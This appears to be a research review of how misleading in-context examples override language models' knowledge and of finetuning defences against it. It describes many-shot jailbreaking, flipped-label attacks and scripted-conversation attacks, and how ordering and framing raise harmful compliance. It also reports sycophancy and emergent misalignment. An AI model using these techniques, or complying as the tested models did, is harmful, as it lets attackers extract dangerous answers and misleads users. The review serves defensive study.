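# Finetuning language models to ignore in-context examples that contradict what they know

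## How examples in a prompt can override what a model knows

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which words the model makes likely next. Its answer to a user's prompt depends on both the weights and the prompt. In-context learning means that the model picks up a task or pattern from the prompt alone, without changing its weights. Each worked example in the prompt, usually a question with its answer, is called a demonstration, or shot. These terms go back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which tested GPT-3 with no demonstrations (zero-shot), one (one-shot), and as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot).

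Demonstrations usually help a model, but they can also lead it to a wrong or harmful answer that it would not have given without them. One defence is to train the model further on prompts that contain misleading demonstrations, with target answers that do not depend on those demonstrations.

A prompt might ask a model whether this film review is positive or negative: "A warm, funny film that I would gladly see again." When the prompt contains no demonstrations, a competent model answers "positive" from its weights, and this answer is called its prior knowledge. The next two versions of the prompt put four other reviews before the question, first with correct labels and then with flipped ones.

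| Review in the prompt | Correct label | Flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| "Dull from the first scene to the last." | negative | positive |
| "The best cast I have seen in years." | positive | negative |
| "I wanted my money back." | negative | positive |
| "Sharp, moving and beautifully shot." | positive | negative |

With the correct labels, the answer stays "positive", which reveals little because prior knowledge and the demonstrations both support it. With the flipped labels, a model that relies on its weights still answers "positive", while one that has picked up the pattern answers "negative". Wei and Zhou (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used this contrast to separate the two influences. They left the labels of the test questions unflipped, so a model that follows the pattern scores below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A score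 close to 50% is harder to interpret, because the small models in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave the flipped label about half the time, as random guessing would. Demonstrations can also mislead a model without reversed labels. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), Liu found on sentiment and other tasks that eight demonstrations with the same label can pull the answer toward that label.

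In-context override occurs when a model follows the examples in its prompt and gives an answer that contradicts what it learned earlier. Other errors on a misleading prompt don't count. If the examples have flipped sentiment labels, a model that could never tell praise from complaint has no knowledge to override, and a model that answers "neutral" isn't following the examples.

Supervised finetuning, unlike in-context learning, changes the model's weights. The developer collects prompts, pairs each with a target answer, and adjusts the weights so that the model assigns the target a higher probability. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, usually the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over the target's word-pieces. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the loss only to the final answer, so the model reads the false demonstrations in its training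 prompts but isn't trained to write them. For the film review, a defender could pair both the correct and the flipped prompt with the target "positive". This target is demonstration-independent, meaning that it stays the same whichever demonstrations the prompt contains.

Finetuning can also make a model more likely to follow examples that contradict what it knows. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training on demonstrations whose labels are arbitrary symbols. That training restored the ability to follow flipped labels, which earlier finetuning on written instructions had weakened. Developers can therefore strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to follow demonstrations over its own knowledge. It is harder to say whether they can make that tendency depend on the merits of the demonstrations.

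### Three kinds of conflict

Experiments on override use quite different material, and "prior knowledge" changes its meaning with it.

**False facts or labels.** Here the examples conflict with a fact or rule that the model knows. Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,500 such conflicts in seven subjects. One prompt contains a made-up law of mechanics, in which force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, three demonstrations that apply it consistently, and a question about the actual average net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The made-up law gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons. Real mechanics uses the change in velocity and gives 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons. A model that answers 24 has worked out the demonstrated rule correctly but applied it where it does not hold. The word "actual" is important because it indicates that the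 question is about real mechanics. The film prompt has no such cue, so a model that answers "negative" there may have reasonably read the task as one with reversed labels.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes prompts that contain a long series of invented dialogues, up to 256 in the company's tests, in which an assistant readily answers dangerous requests. The attacker's real request comes last. None of the dialogues has to contain a false statement. They can override the model's tendency to refuse such requests, which developers train into it after it has learned language. Calling this tendency "prior knowledge" is a stretch, because the model may well know the information it was trained to withhold. Ackerman and Panickssery's *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) also includes a milder variant in which the invented assistant insults the user.

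In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put one or two failed solutions to a problem in the prompt, told the model to check them, and had it solve the problem again. These drafts are not strictly demonstrations, since they address the same question the model has to answer. Prior knowledge here means the ability to solve the problem, which is a matter of degree. The researchers sampled 16 answers per question and kept only problems on which strong models had produced both right and wrong solutions.

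Override can be partial in this last setting. Suppose a model has to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8. One solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. A failed draft might be (8 − 4) × 7 − 8, which gives 20. The model may reject that answer but still reuse 8 − 4 in its next attempt. Cheng and colleagues compared solutions to such puzzles as trees of operations, and found that solutions written after a failed draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without one.

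The right behaviour also depends on the kind of conflict. A model should refuse a dangerous request no matter how many example dialogues show it complying. A failed attempt in the prompt gives the model some useful information, because it rules out one approach. When the examples contain unusual facts or labels, whether the model should follow them depends on what the user wants. Success on one kind of conflict is therefore weak evidence of success on the others.

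### Why a defence is wanted, and why it is delicate

Developers cannot vouch for everything that enters a prompt. Software may retrieve mislabelled examples, a system that revises its own drafts puts its earlier mistakes back into the prompt, and attackers deliberately write harmful dialogues. Simpler remedies than finetuning have drawbacks. A strict limit on prompt length would stop many-shot jailbreaking, but Anthropic did not want to deprive users of the benefits of long inputs. Warnings in the prompt are also insufficient. On most of the benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues used, models still did worse with a draft marked as incorrect than with no draft. Finetuning is attractive because it builds the correction into the model's weights, so users do not have to do anything.

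The ability that lets a model learn a new task from a prompt also lets demonstrations mislead it. Wei and Zhou replaced the labels "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", so a model that ignores the demonstrations can't learn what the labels mean and fails the task. Anthropic found that performance on harmless tasks and the success of the jailbreak both increase with the number of demonstrations, following a power law.

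Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, found a similar link when they gave models definitions of toxic speech from other data sets. The model that corrected the most errors also changed the most right answers to wrong ones.

Sometimes a model should follow demonstrations that contradict its prior knowledge. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, compare two projects that classify political events. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or an issue. CAMEO does not count gatherings in support of a person or policy as protests. A researcher who uses CAMEO might show a model four reports of supportive rallies, each labeled "not a protest". Without these examples, the model would probably answer "protest", which is wrong under CAMEO's definition.

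Demonstrations can help a model adopt definitions that contradict what it knows. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reassigned definitions in three political codebooks, so that each affected label came with another category's definition. Without demonstrations, models rarely adopted the new scheme. When the prompt included demonstrations, relabelling them to match the new definitions substantially raised the models' scores under that scheme. The researchers also finetuned two models on human-labelled texts. This was ordinary finetuning, not meant to make the models resist their prompts, but both then kept more firmly to the original scheme on all three data sets. Training that rewards a model for giving the same answer regardless of the demonstrations could plausibly make it even less likely to adopt a new scheme.

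The CAMEO prompt and the flipped film prompt can look much alike because each has four examples with labels that contradict ordinary usage. They differ only in the user's purpose, which a prompt may or may not state.

### What the evidence has to measure

To justify this kind of finetuning, researchers have to measure separately how much it reduces the tendency of examples in a prompt to override what the model knows, what the model loses, and whether the improvement extends to formats that weren't used in training.

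A sound measure of override starts with the questions a model answers correctly without misleading material. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies training that teaches a model to answer a prompt with a misleading addition as it answers the same prompt without it. The paper uses "cue" for any text that points to an answer without valid evidence, including wrong demonstrations. Harmful-cue following is the share of initially correct questions on which a wrong cue makes the model give the cued answer. For example, if a model labels 90 of 100 film reviews correctly unaided, but demonstrations with flipped labels make it mislabel 63 of those 90, the rate is 70%. If it mislabels only 18 of the 90 after finetuning, the rate falls by 50 percentage points to 20%.

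Other studies use similar measures. Casanova and colleagues' corruption rate counts every correct answer that becomes wrong, whether or not the new answer matches the misleading material. Li and colleagues report a Reality Rate, which is the number of true answers divided by the total of true answers and answers that follow the false rule. It leaves out all other answers, so a model that gives 30 true, 30 rule-following and 40 unrelated answers scores 50%, the same as one that gives 50 true and 50 rule-following answers. It also does not require that the model answered each question correctly unaided.

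A single rate is not enough to measure harmful compliance, because the effect depends on the number of demonstrations. A shot curve plots how strongly the model follows the demonstrations against how many there are. Its vertical axis can show the share of harmful responses, or the negative log-likelihood of a particular harmful response, which falls as that response becomes more probable. If training only shifts the curve, an attacker needs more demonstrations to get the same effect, whereas flattening the curve weakens the effect of each additional demonstration. The measure for earlier wrong attempts is the model's accuracy without them in the prompt minus its accuracy with them.

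None of these figures shows whether finetuning also makes the model ignore correct context. As Wu, Wu and Zou point out in *ClashEval* (2024), a model can excel at a test that contains only wrong context by always ignoring context. A second measure therefore has to capture context utilisation, the benefit that a model draws from correct demonstrations or other correct context. Gupta and colleagues take the questions that the model gets wrong unaided and count how often a correct cue leads it to the right answer, which they call helpful-cue following. They count a fix as selective if harmful-cue following drops by at least 5 points and helpful-cue following drops by no more than half as much. In the film example, suppose correct demonstrations repaired 6 of the 10 missed reviews before finetuning and only 3 afterwards. Helpful-cue following would then have dropped by 30 points, more than half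 the 50-point drop in harmful-cue following, so the fix would not count as selective.

A correct cue may give the model the answer, so its ability to learn from examples needs a separate test. Ackerman and Panickssery gave their model strings of ones and zeros paired with matching strings of "odds" and "evens", without instructions, so the model could learn the task only from the examples. General ability also needs testing, including accuracy on ordinary questions, quality of conversation and, for safety training, how often the model refuses harmless requests.

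Researchers disagree about what counts as success in context utilisation, so scores need careful interpretation. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports results for correct, conflicting and irrelevant contexts separately. It counts following a conflicting context as success, because a retrieved document may be more recent than the model's memory. A defence against override is meant to stop the model from following such contexts, so it would lose those points. Its score on correct contexts is the better measure, and an average over all three types would hide it.

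Researchers test whether the gain extends to new formats by measuring override again on a held-out format, a kind of misleading prompt that was not in the training data. Gupta and colleagues trained on one kind of cue, a suggested answer, and tested on five others, including wrong few-shot examples and a planted earlier answer. Results are best compared by the share of the original override that training removes in each format. For example, a fall from 70% to 20% on the trained format removes about 71% of it, while a fall from 60% to 54% on a held-out format removes 10%. "Held-out" can also mean only new questions in the old format, and a model can pass that easier test but still follow a kind of misleading prompt that was not in its training data.

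## Tests of models that have not had this training

Since 2023, researchers have measured how models behave without this training, first using flipped labels and later using scripted conversations and harmful advice. The results vary widely between models, and model size explains less of the variation than early experiments suggested.

### Flipped labels and model size

In their 2023 experiments, Wei and Zhou gave models six two-way classification tasks, such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, and flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels, from none to all. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations of each class. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. Reversing all its answers would have lowered its accuracy to 9.7%, so the actual drop was about 84% of the drop from a complete reversal. Small models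 changed much less and often stayed at or above the 50% expected from guessing.

Wei and Zhou concluded that models gain the ability to override prior knowledge as they get larger. Google's PaLM models allow the cleanest comparison, because all three sizes, from 8 to 540 billion parameters, had the same training data. The OpenAI results are harder to interpret. The largest GPT-3 model has about 175 billion parameters, but its accuracy fell only to the level of guessing when the labels were flipped. The researchers therefore counted it as a small model, which makes the conclusion about size partly circular.

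They also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, which Google had finetuned on many tasks phrased as instructions. With all labels flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Instruction tuning made the models less likely to follow flipped labels, although that was not its purpose. It did not make them worse at learning from examples in general, since the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 percentage points when the labels were "foo" and "bar". The effect may depend on the training recipe, because text-davinci-002, from a family that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, readily followed flipped labels.

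### Reversed rules and repeated labels in small models

Two later studies of small open models seem to conflict. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* reports that such models cannot adopt reversed labels, while Liu found that the labels in a prompt can almost completely override what the models know.

*Semantic Anchors* tests eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, with up to eight demonstrations. Its main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. This rate is uninformative because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which always differ, so no model could score above zero. The accuracies are more useful, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

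| Model | No examples | 8 correct | 1 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 90.5 | 91.9 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4 | 92.5 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.2 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.1 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

In a two-way task, every wrong label is the flipped one, so the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the flipped label in 62.6% of its answers after eight flipped examples, a partial reversal. Its accuracy was still falling steeply when the experiment stopped at eight examples; Wei and Zhou used 32. The data support a narrower conclusion than the paper's, which is that eight flipped examples greatly reduce the accuracy of many small models without consistently reversing their answers. The instruction-tuned Llama was more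 accurate than the base version on six of the eight tasks, which fits the earlier comparison of PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

Accuracy alone can also exaggerate how often examples override what a model knows. On a news task with four topics, *Semantic Anchors* shifted every label in the examples by one place, so that "world" became "sports" and so on. The instruction-tuned Llama gave the true topic in 43.9% of its answers, the demonstrated one in 20.8%, and neither in about 35%. Random choice would have produced the demonstrated label 25% of the time, so most of the lost accuracy came from confusion.

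Other results suggest that small models can make some progress on reversed rules. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested seven models of about one billion parameters each. They gave the models 4 to 32 examples with consistently changed labels and counted the changed label as correct. All seven models scored higher than they did without examples. But a model that knows the task starts with a low score on this test, so part of the gain could come from moving toward random guessing. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model also learned to give flipped labels on financial news, but it needed substantially more examples to do this than to adopt a persona. These findings make it unlikely that models are inherently unable to learn reversed labels, and suggest that they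 mostly need more examples than *Semantic Anchors* supplied.

Liu's experiments used a simpler task. In the main one, six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters were given eight examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. They ranked "dog" above "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples included both labels. Qwen3-8B, the largest model, scored 86% with both labels, 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and 0% when all eight were. One correctly labelled example just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect.

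In another version, Liu used five nonsense words as labels. Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of permitted answers. This is plausible, but when every label in a prompt is a nonsense word, another nonsense word is a natural answer, so the low probability of "dog" is weak evidence that the models have lost knowledge.

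The two studies do not really conflict, because a small model can be bad at following flipped labels and still be very easily swayed by a repeated label. Following flipped labels requires a model to tell praise from complaint and then reverse the answer, while following eight identical labels only requires it to repeat a word. A flipped prompt also contains both labels, so a model that picks only from the labels it has seen can still give the true one.

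The largest effects Liu reports may also overstate the risk in ordinary chat. When instruction-tuned models received prompts as plain text, the gap between results with same-label and balanced examples was 52 to 87 points. The usual chat format reduced the gap to 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B. It reversed the gap for Qwen2.5 7B, and the reason remains unclear.

### A pattern against an instruction

Classification tests use one-word answers and mostly small or old models. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested 13 newer models in conversations. The user first gives an instruction, such as to reply "USA" to every question. The researchers then insert up to 50 scripted exchanges in which the assistant does something else, such as replying "EU". After these, the user asks a new question and the model writes its own reply. Each model had 420 trials per instruction, with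 35 sets of questions at each of 12 conversation lengths.

Five of the instructions required a fixed reply. Eight others required a reply that varied, such as translating each question into Russian while the scripted assistant translated it into French, or answering in Python while the scripted assistant used JavaScript. The table shows how often each model followed the instruction on average, and the shortest tested script at which it followed it in at most half of the trials.

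| Model | Fixed replies: average | Fixed: scripted turns to reach half | Varied replies: average | Varied: scripted turns to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | not reached | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
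| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

The range from 1% to 99% applies to fixed replies. In these trials, four models abandoned the instruction at least half the time after a single contrary turn, while Llama 3.3 still followed it 95% of the time after 50 such turns. Half of the 12 conversation lengths tested were eight turns or fewer, so a test of long conversations would give lower averages for most models.

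Size does not account for the differences. The larger Gemma and Qwen3 models did slightly worse on fixed replies than the smaller models in the same families. Scores on GPQA (difficult science questions) and IFBench (instruction following) did not predict resistance on fixed replies either. On varied replies, the correlation with IFBench scores was 0.55, just short of statistical significance. Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for the Llama models' success on fixed replies.

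Most models followed the instruction more often when replies varied. This could be because they had to engage with each question, or because the scripted replies were not all the same. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran two further tests on three models. In one, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities" while the scripted assistant always said "economics". The model had to engage with the question but give a one-word reply, and the results resembled those for fixed replies. In the other, the model had to write a few sentences about a random animal, whatever the question, while the scripted assistant wrote about geography. Models followed the instruction at least as often as in the other varied tasks.

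Variety therefore seems to matter more than engagement. Camassa and Shiller suggest that exact repetition triggers a simple copying process in the network. But the varied replies were also longer, so their tests do not separate variety from length. The two Llama models also reverse the trend, averaging lower on varied replies than on fixed ones. A defence tested only on one-word answers could look much better or worse than it would in normal conversation, depending on the model.

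#### When the instruction is true or false

In most of these conversations, nothing a model knows makes one reply better than the other, whether the choice is between "USA" and "EU" or between Russian and French. The experiment therefore mainly measures whether examples override an instruction, rather than whether they override knowledge.

Two of the fixed-reply instructions are more relevant here because they involve a fact that models know. In one, the user asks for "The earth is round" and the scripted assistant says "The earth is flat". The other swaps the two sentences. Models followed the true instruction in 33% of trials and the false one in 23%. In a similar pair about attitudes, they followed "I love being helpful" in 32% of trials and "I hate being helpful" in 18%. On average, models kept following an instruction somewhat longer when it agreed with their training.

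Most of this effect comes from a few models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the agreeable instructions in 87% of trials and their opposites in 6%. The gap was 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 for GPT-5.2 and close to zero for several others. A low score also means something different when the instruction is false, because a model that abandons "The earth is flat" for the scripted "The earth is round" is switching to a statement it knows is true. Even the true instruction is an imperfect test of override, because a model that replies "The earth is flat" when asked, for example, for the capital of France is repeating a phrase rather than answering wrongly about the earth.

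#### Reasoning before the answer

Camassa and Shiller also let two models write out their reasoning before replying. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in 64% of fixed-reply trials, up from 17%, and in 92% of varied-reply trials, up from 57%. (The main table lists its score without reasoning as 10%, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.) Hermes 4 rose from 2% to 68% in fixed-reply trials and from 4% to 60% in varied-reply trials.

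The written reasoning shows two different ways to fail. In one conversation, Hermes 4 worked out that it should reply "USA", but then replied "EU". In another, it noticed that the user had asked for Russian and that 43 earlier replies were in French, and decided that the user had probably meant French. That is wrong under the test's rules, but a person could have concluded the same, since the user had never objected to the French.

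Models' self-reports are no substitute for testing their resistance. When researchers asked models to predict their next reply, the models predicted they would follow the instruction 14% of the time but followed it 27% of the time. Asking for a prediction also changed how some models behaved, raising GPT-5.2's score on fixed replies by 23 points and lowering Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 27.

#### Which stage of training helps

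The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models at several stages of training, which let Camassa and Shiller compare three versions of the same 32-billion-parameter model. The first had only supervised finetuning. The second added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The third added reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

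| OLMo 3.1 32B after | Fixed replies | Varied replies |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 4% | 4% |
| DPO | 11% | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11% | 22% |

DPO gave the largest gain, and reinforcement learning added no further gain. The improvement was clearest after one contrary turn, when the rate rose from 43% to 85% for fixed replies and from 30% to 94% for varied ones. The improvement did not last over more turns, and with fixed replies all three versions were at zero by 16 turns.

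These figures are weak evidence on whether supervised finetuning can work as a defence. The comparison included no version from before supervised finetuning, so the effect of that step is unknown. Also, DPO may have helped because of the answers in its data rather than its training method.

A single contrary example can be enough to override an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5 14B to interpret one word as another, for 870 ordered pairs of words. In their illustration, the model is told to read "letter" as "mouse" and then has to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the substituted word from 0% to 59%. Adding one ordinary sentence after the instruction, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", switched the model's preference back to the original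 word. The same kind of sentence had almost no effect without the instruction. This conflict is also between two parts of the prompt, but here the contrary example agrees with the model's existing knowledge, which may be why one is enough.

### Narrow examples and unrelated questions

Harmful examples in a prompt can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and first observed it in models finetuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) found it without finetuning in models from the Gemini, Kimi, Grok and Qwen families. With 16 narrow examples in the prompt, between 1% and 24% of the answers to harmless, unrelated questions were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Two examples were sometimes enough. Larger models were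 usually more susceptible, and reasoning did not reliably prevent the effect.

Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context. The effect weakened when they told models to prioritize safety and grew when they told them to prioritize the context, as this explanation predicts. They do not attribute protection against the effect to any stage of training.

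Later work on newer models found that the effect of in-context examples depends heavily on how the prompt presents them. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial or sports advice, presenting the same text either as the assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, most of them unrelated to the advice. When the advice appeared as documents, less than 1% of the model's answers were misaligned. When it appeared as earlier answers, that share was 30 percentage points higher for financial advice and 31.6 points higher for sports advice. For false beliefs, the gap was 16.4 points.

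Changing the wording around the documents could remove this protection. When the prompt told Gemini to continue in the style of the financial documents, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68%. The same instruction with safe documents produced no misaligned answers, so the effect needs both harmful text and a prompt that presents it as behaviour to continue. A system message that labelled the text as untrusted evidence reduced the share of misaligned answers from 40–56% to 0%, with 105 trials per condition. The researchers did not test attacks designed to get around that message.

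GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not show this effect. Grok 4.1 did, but its gaps of 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 for false beliefs were smaller than Gemini's. A set of open Qwen and Mistral models mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight financial examples and weakened in longer prompts, as the model began to refuse.

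That differs from many-shot jailbreaking, which succeeds more often with more demonstrations. Many-shot jailbreaking tests whether a model will answer a harmful request, whereas tests of emergent misalignment use harmless questions. The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 show that a capable model need not be susceptible to these narrow examples. This study did not test whether the models resist flipped labels or scripted conversations.

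### Harmless and harmful examples in one prompt

Examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests could teach a model to comply with any request, or only with harmful ones. To distinguish these possibilities, Dai and Patel (2026) mixed harmful examples with ordinary ones, in which the assistant helps with a harmless request, in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* They tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random selections of examples.

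If the models had learned only that the assistant complies, the mixture would not have mattered at a given total. It did matter in all four models, though only slightly in GPT-OSS-20B, which rarely complied with any mixture. To measure what the harmless examples contributed, Dai and Patel fitted this equation to the results:

logit P = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

Here P is the probability that the model complies with the final harmful request, logit P is the logarithm of the odds P / (1 − P), and N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples. If β₂ is negative, harmless examples make compliance less likely.

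For Gemma 4 31B, β₂ was −0.201. With natural logarithms, going from no harmless examples to 31 changes the logit by −0.201 × log 32, or about −0.70, which halves the odds of compliance. Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly, with a β₂ of −0.178. OLMo 3.1 32B showed no clear effect. GPT-OSS-20B had a β₂ of +0.032, so the same 31 examples would raise its odds of compliance, which started low, by about 12%.

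Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples cue some models to take their usual helpful and harmless role. Compliance also depended heavily on the order of the examples. With 32 of each kind, it was highest when the harmful ones came last, and moving them to the beginning lowered it by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. This agrees with Liu's finding that one correct label just before the question could outweigh seven wrong ones. A test that always puts misleading examples in the same place can therefore over- or understate their effect.

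Models can also copy the form of the examples without copying their behaviour. When every scripted answer began with "Answer:", Llama began 86.9% of its refusals the same way, while Gemma almost never did. A measure that counted any imitation as override would misclassify those Llama refusals.

Dai and Patel examined the same three stages of OLMo as Camassa and Shiller. After supervised finetuning alone, harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The estimated β₂ of +0.092 means that 31 harmless examples would raise the odds of compliance by about 38%. The effect was no longer detectable after DPO, and it remained undetectable after reinforcement learning, which lowered overall compliance. Dai and Patel therefore credit preference training with separating general helpfulness from compliance with harmful requests. However, harmful examples still increased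 compliance in the finished model.

The results of both studies thus favour preference training, but both used the same versions of one model, so they are not independent evidence about training in general. Another developer's supervised finetuning or preference data could lead to a different result. The older comparison of PaLM and Flan-PaLM, which used flipped labels, had already linked one kind of instruction finetuning to in-context examples overriding prior knowledge less.

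### Why baselines cannot predict the effect of finetuning

None of these experiments compares a model finetuned on misleading examples with an otherwise identical model finetuned without them. Most compare finished models that differ in size, data, chat format and much else. The OLMo versions come closer, but each training stage changes both the method and the data, so they cannot isolate the effect of training on target answers that do not depend on the in-context examples.

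Some of the tested models may have had such training. Developers rarely publish everything that goes into a model, and Dai and Patel suspect that GPT-OSS-20B had received safety training against long series of harmful examples. If so, that training partly explains its low compliance. When a model already resists a kind of prompt, further finetuning has little left to correct, so a small improvement would not mean that the method is weak.

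A model that resists misleading examples may also ignore helpful ones. The scripted replies in Camassa and Shiller's conversations always contradict the instruction, so Llama 3.3's 99% on fixed replies does not measure whether it can tell when earlier replies are worth following. To find out what targeted finetuning changes, researchers have to train one copy of a model on misleading examples and another on the same amount of ordinary material, then test each on both misleading and helpful prompts.

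## How the training examples are built, and what they teach

To train a model to ignore misleading demonstrations, a developer needs prompts whose demonstrations point to a wrong answer. The developer can build these from ordinary labelled data. Choosing prompts that teach the model when to ignore demonstrations is harder, because a model can do well on most prompts with misleading demonstrations by ignoring every demonstration.

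### The recipe and its loss

The developer first asks the model each question without demonstrations and keeps only the questions it answers correctly. If the model labels "A warm, funny film that I would gladly see again" as positive, that review stays in the set. The developer then puts misleading demonstrations before this review, such as four reviews with flipped labels, and keeps "positive" as the target.

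The developer computes the loss only on the answer, so that the model does not learn to write the flipped labels itself. They also mix in ordinary training data so that the model keeps its other abilities.

For demonstrations D, a question q and a target y, the loss is

L = −log P(y | D, q)

where P is the probability that the model currently gives the target. Suppose the flipped reviews leave "positive" with a probability of only 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.30. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.11.

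A prompt changes the model more when its loss is larger. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores, one for each possible next word-piece, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the target's score is P − 1. Training therefore pushes that score up with a strength of 0.9 when P is 0.1, but only 0.1 when P is 0.9. Most of the learning comes from prompts whose demonstrations actually mislead the model. If the demonstrations are correct and the model already gives "positive" a probability of 0.98, the loss is 0.02 and the weights hardly change.

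### Origins in work on sycophancy

An early version of this method aimed to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained Google's Flan-PaLM models to judge a claim independently of the user's stated opinion. Their prompts contained no demonstrations, so the opinion was the only part that could mislead the model.

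The training examples are claims made from labelled examples in 17 public classification data sets. A review labelled as positive gives the true claim "'this movie is great' is positive sentiment", and adding "not" makes it false. In each prompt, an invented professor of linguistics agrees or disagrees with the claim at random, and the model has to say whether it agrees with the claim. The correct answer depends only on whether the claim is true. The professor's name, age and universities vary, as does the order of the two options, but the wording around them stays the same.

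The researchers then filtered the data by removing the opinions from 100,000 prompts, testing each model on the claims alone, and dropping every claim that the model judged wrongly. A model cannot learn that truth is independent of opinion if it cannot tell what is true. If a claim is equally likely to be true or false and the model has no idea which, its best option is to give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. Such claims would train it to guess whenever a user states an opinion. The filter was important for the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, which behaved erratically after training on unfiltered data but was almost perfect on one of the tests after full filtering.

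That test used 2,500 plainly false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Without a user opinion, all but the smallest model rejected the sums almost every time. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics and endorsed the sum, the models tended to agree. After 1,000 steps of finetuning on a mix of five parts new data to one part ordinary instruction data, the three larger models rejected nearly all the sums whether or not the user endorsed them. The training data contained no mathematics. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse and agreed with every false sum, possibly because it had passed the filter by guessing.

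In the other test, models gave opinions on questions without a correct answer, in politics, philosophy and language research. The trained models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often than before training.

Wei and colleagues also varied the mixture and the length of training. For the larger models, a mixture with only 16% new data improved the results on sums, but removing the ordinary data entirely did harm. On the opinion questions, a larger share of new data almost always helped. Training beyond 1,000 steps gradually made the models more sycophantic again. Scores on two broad benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, changed by between −1.6% and +0.6%, which is no worse than the change from 1,000 more steps of ordinary instruction tuning.

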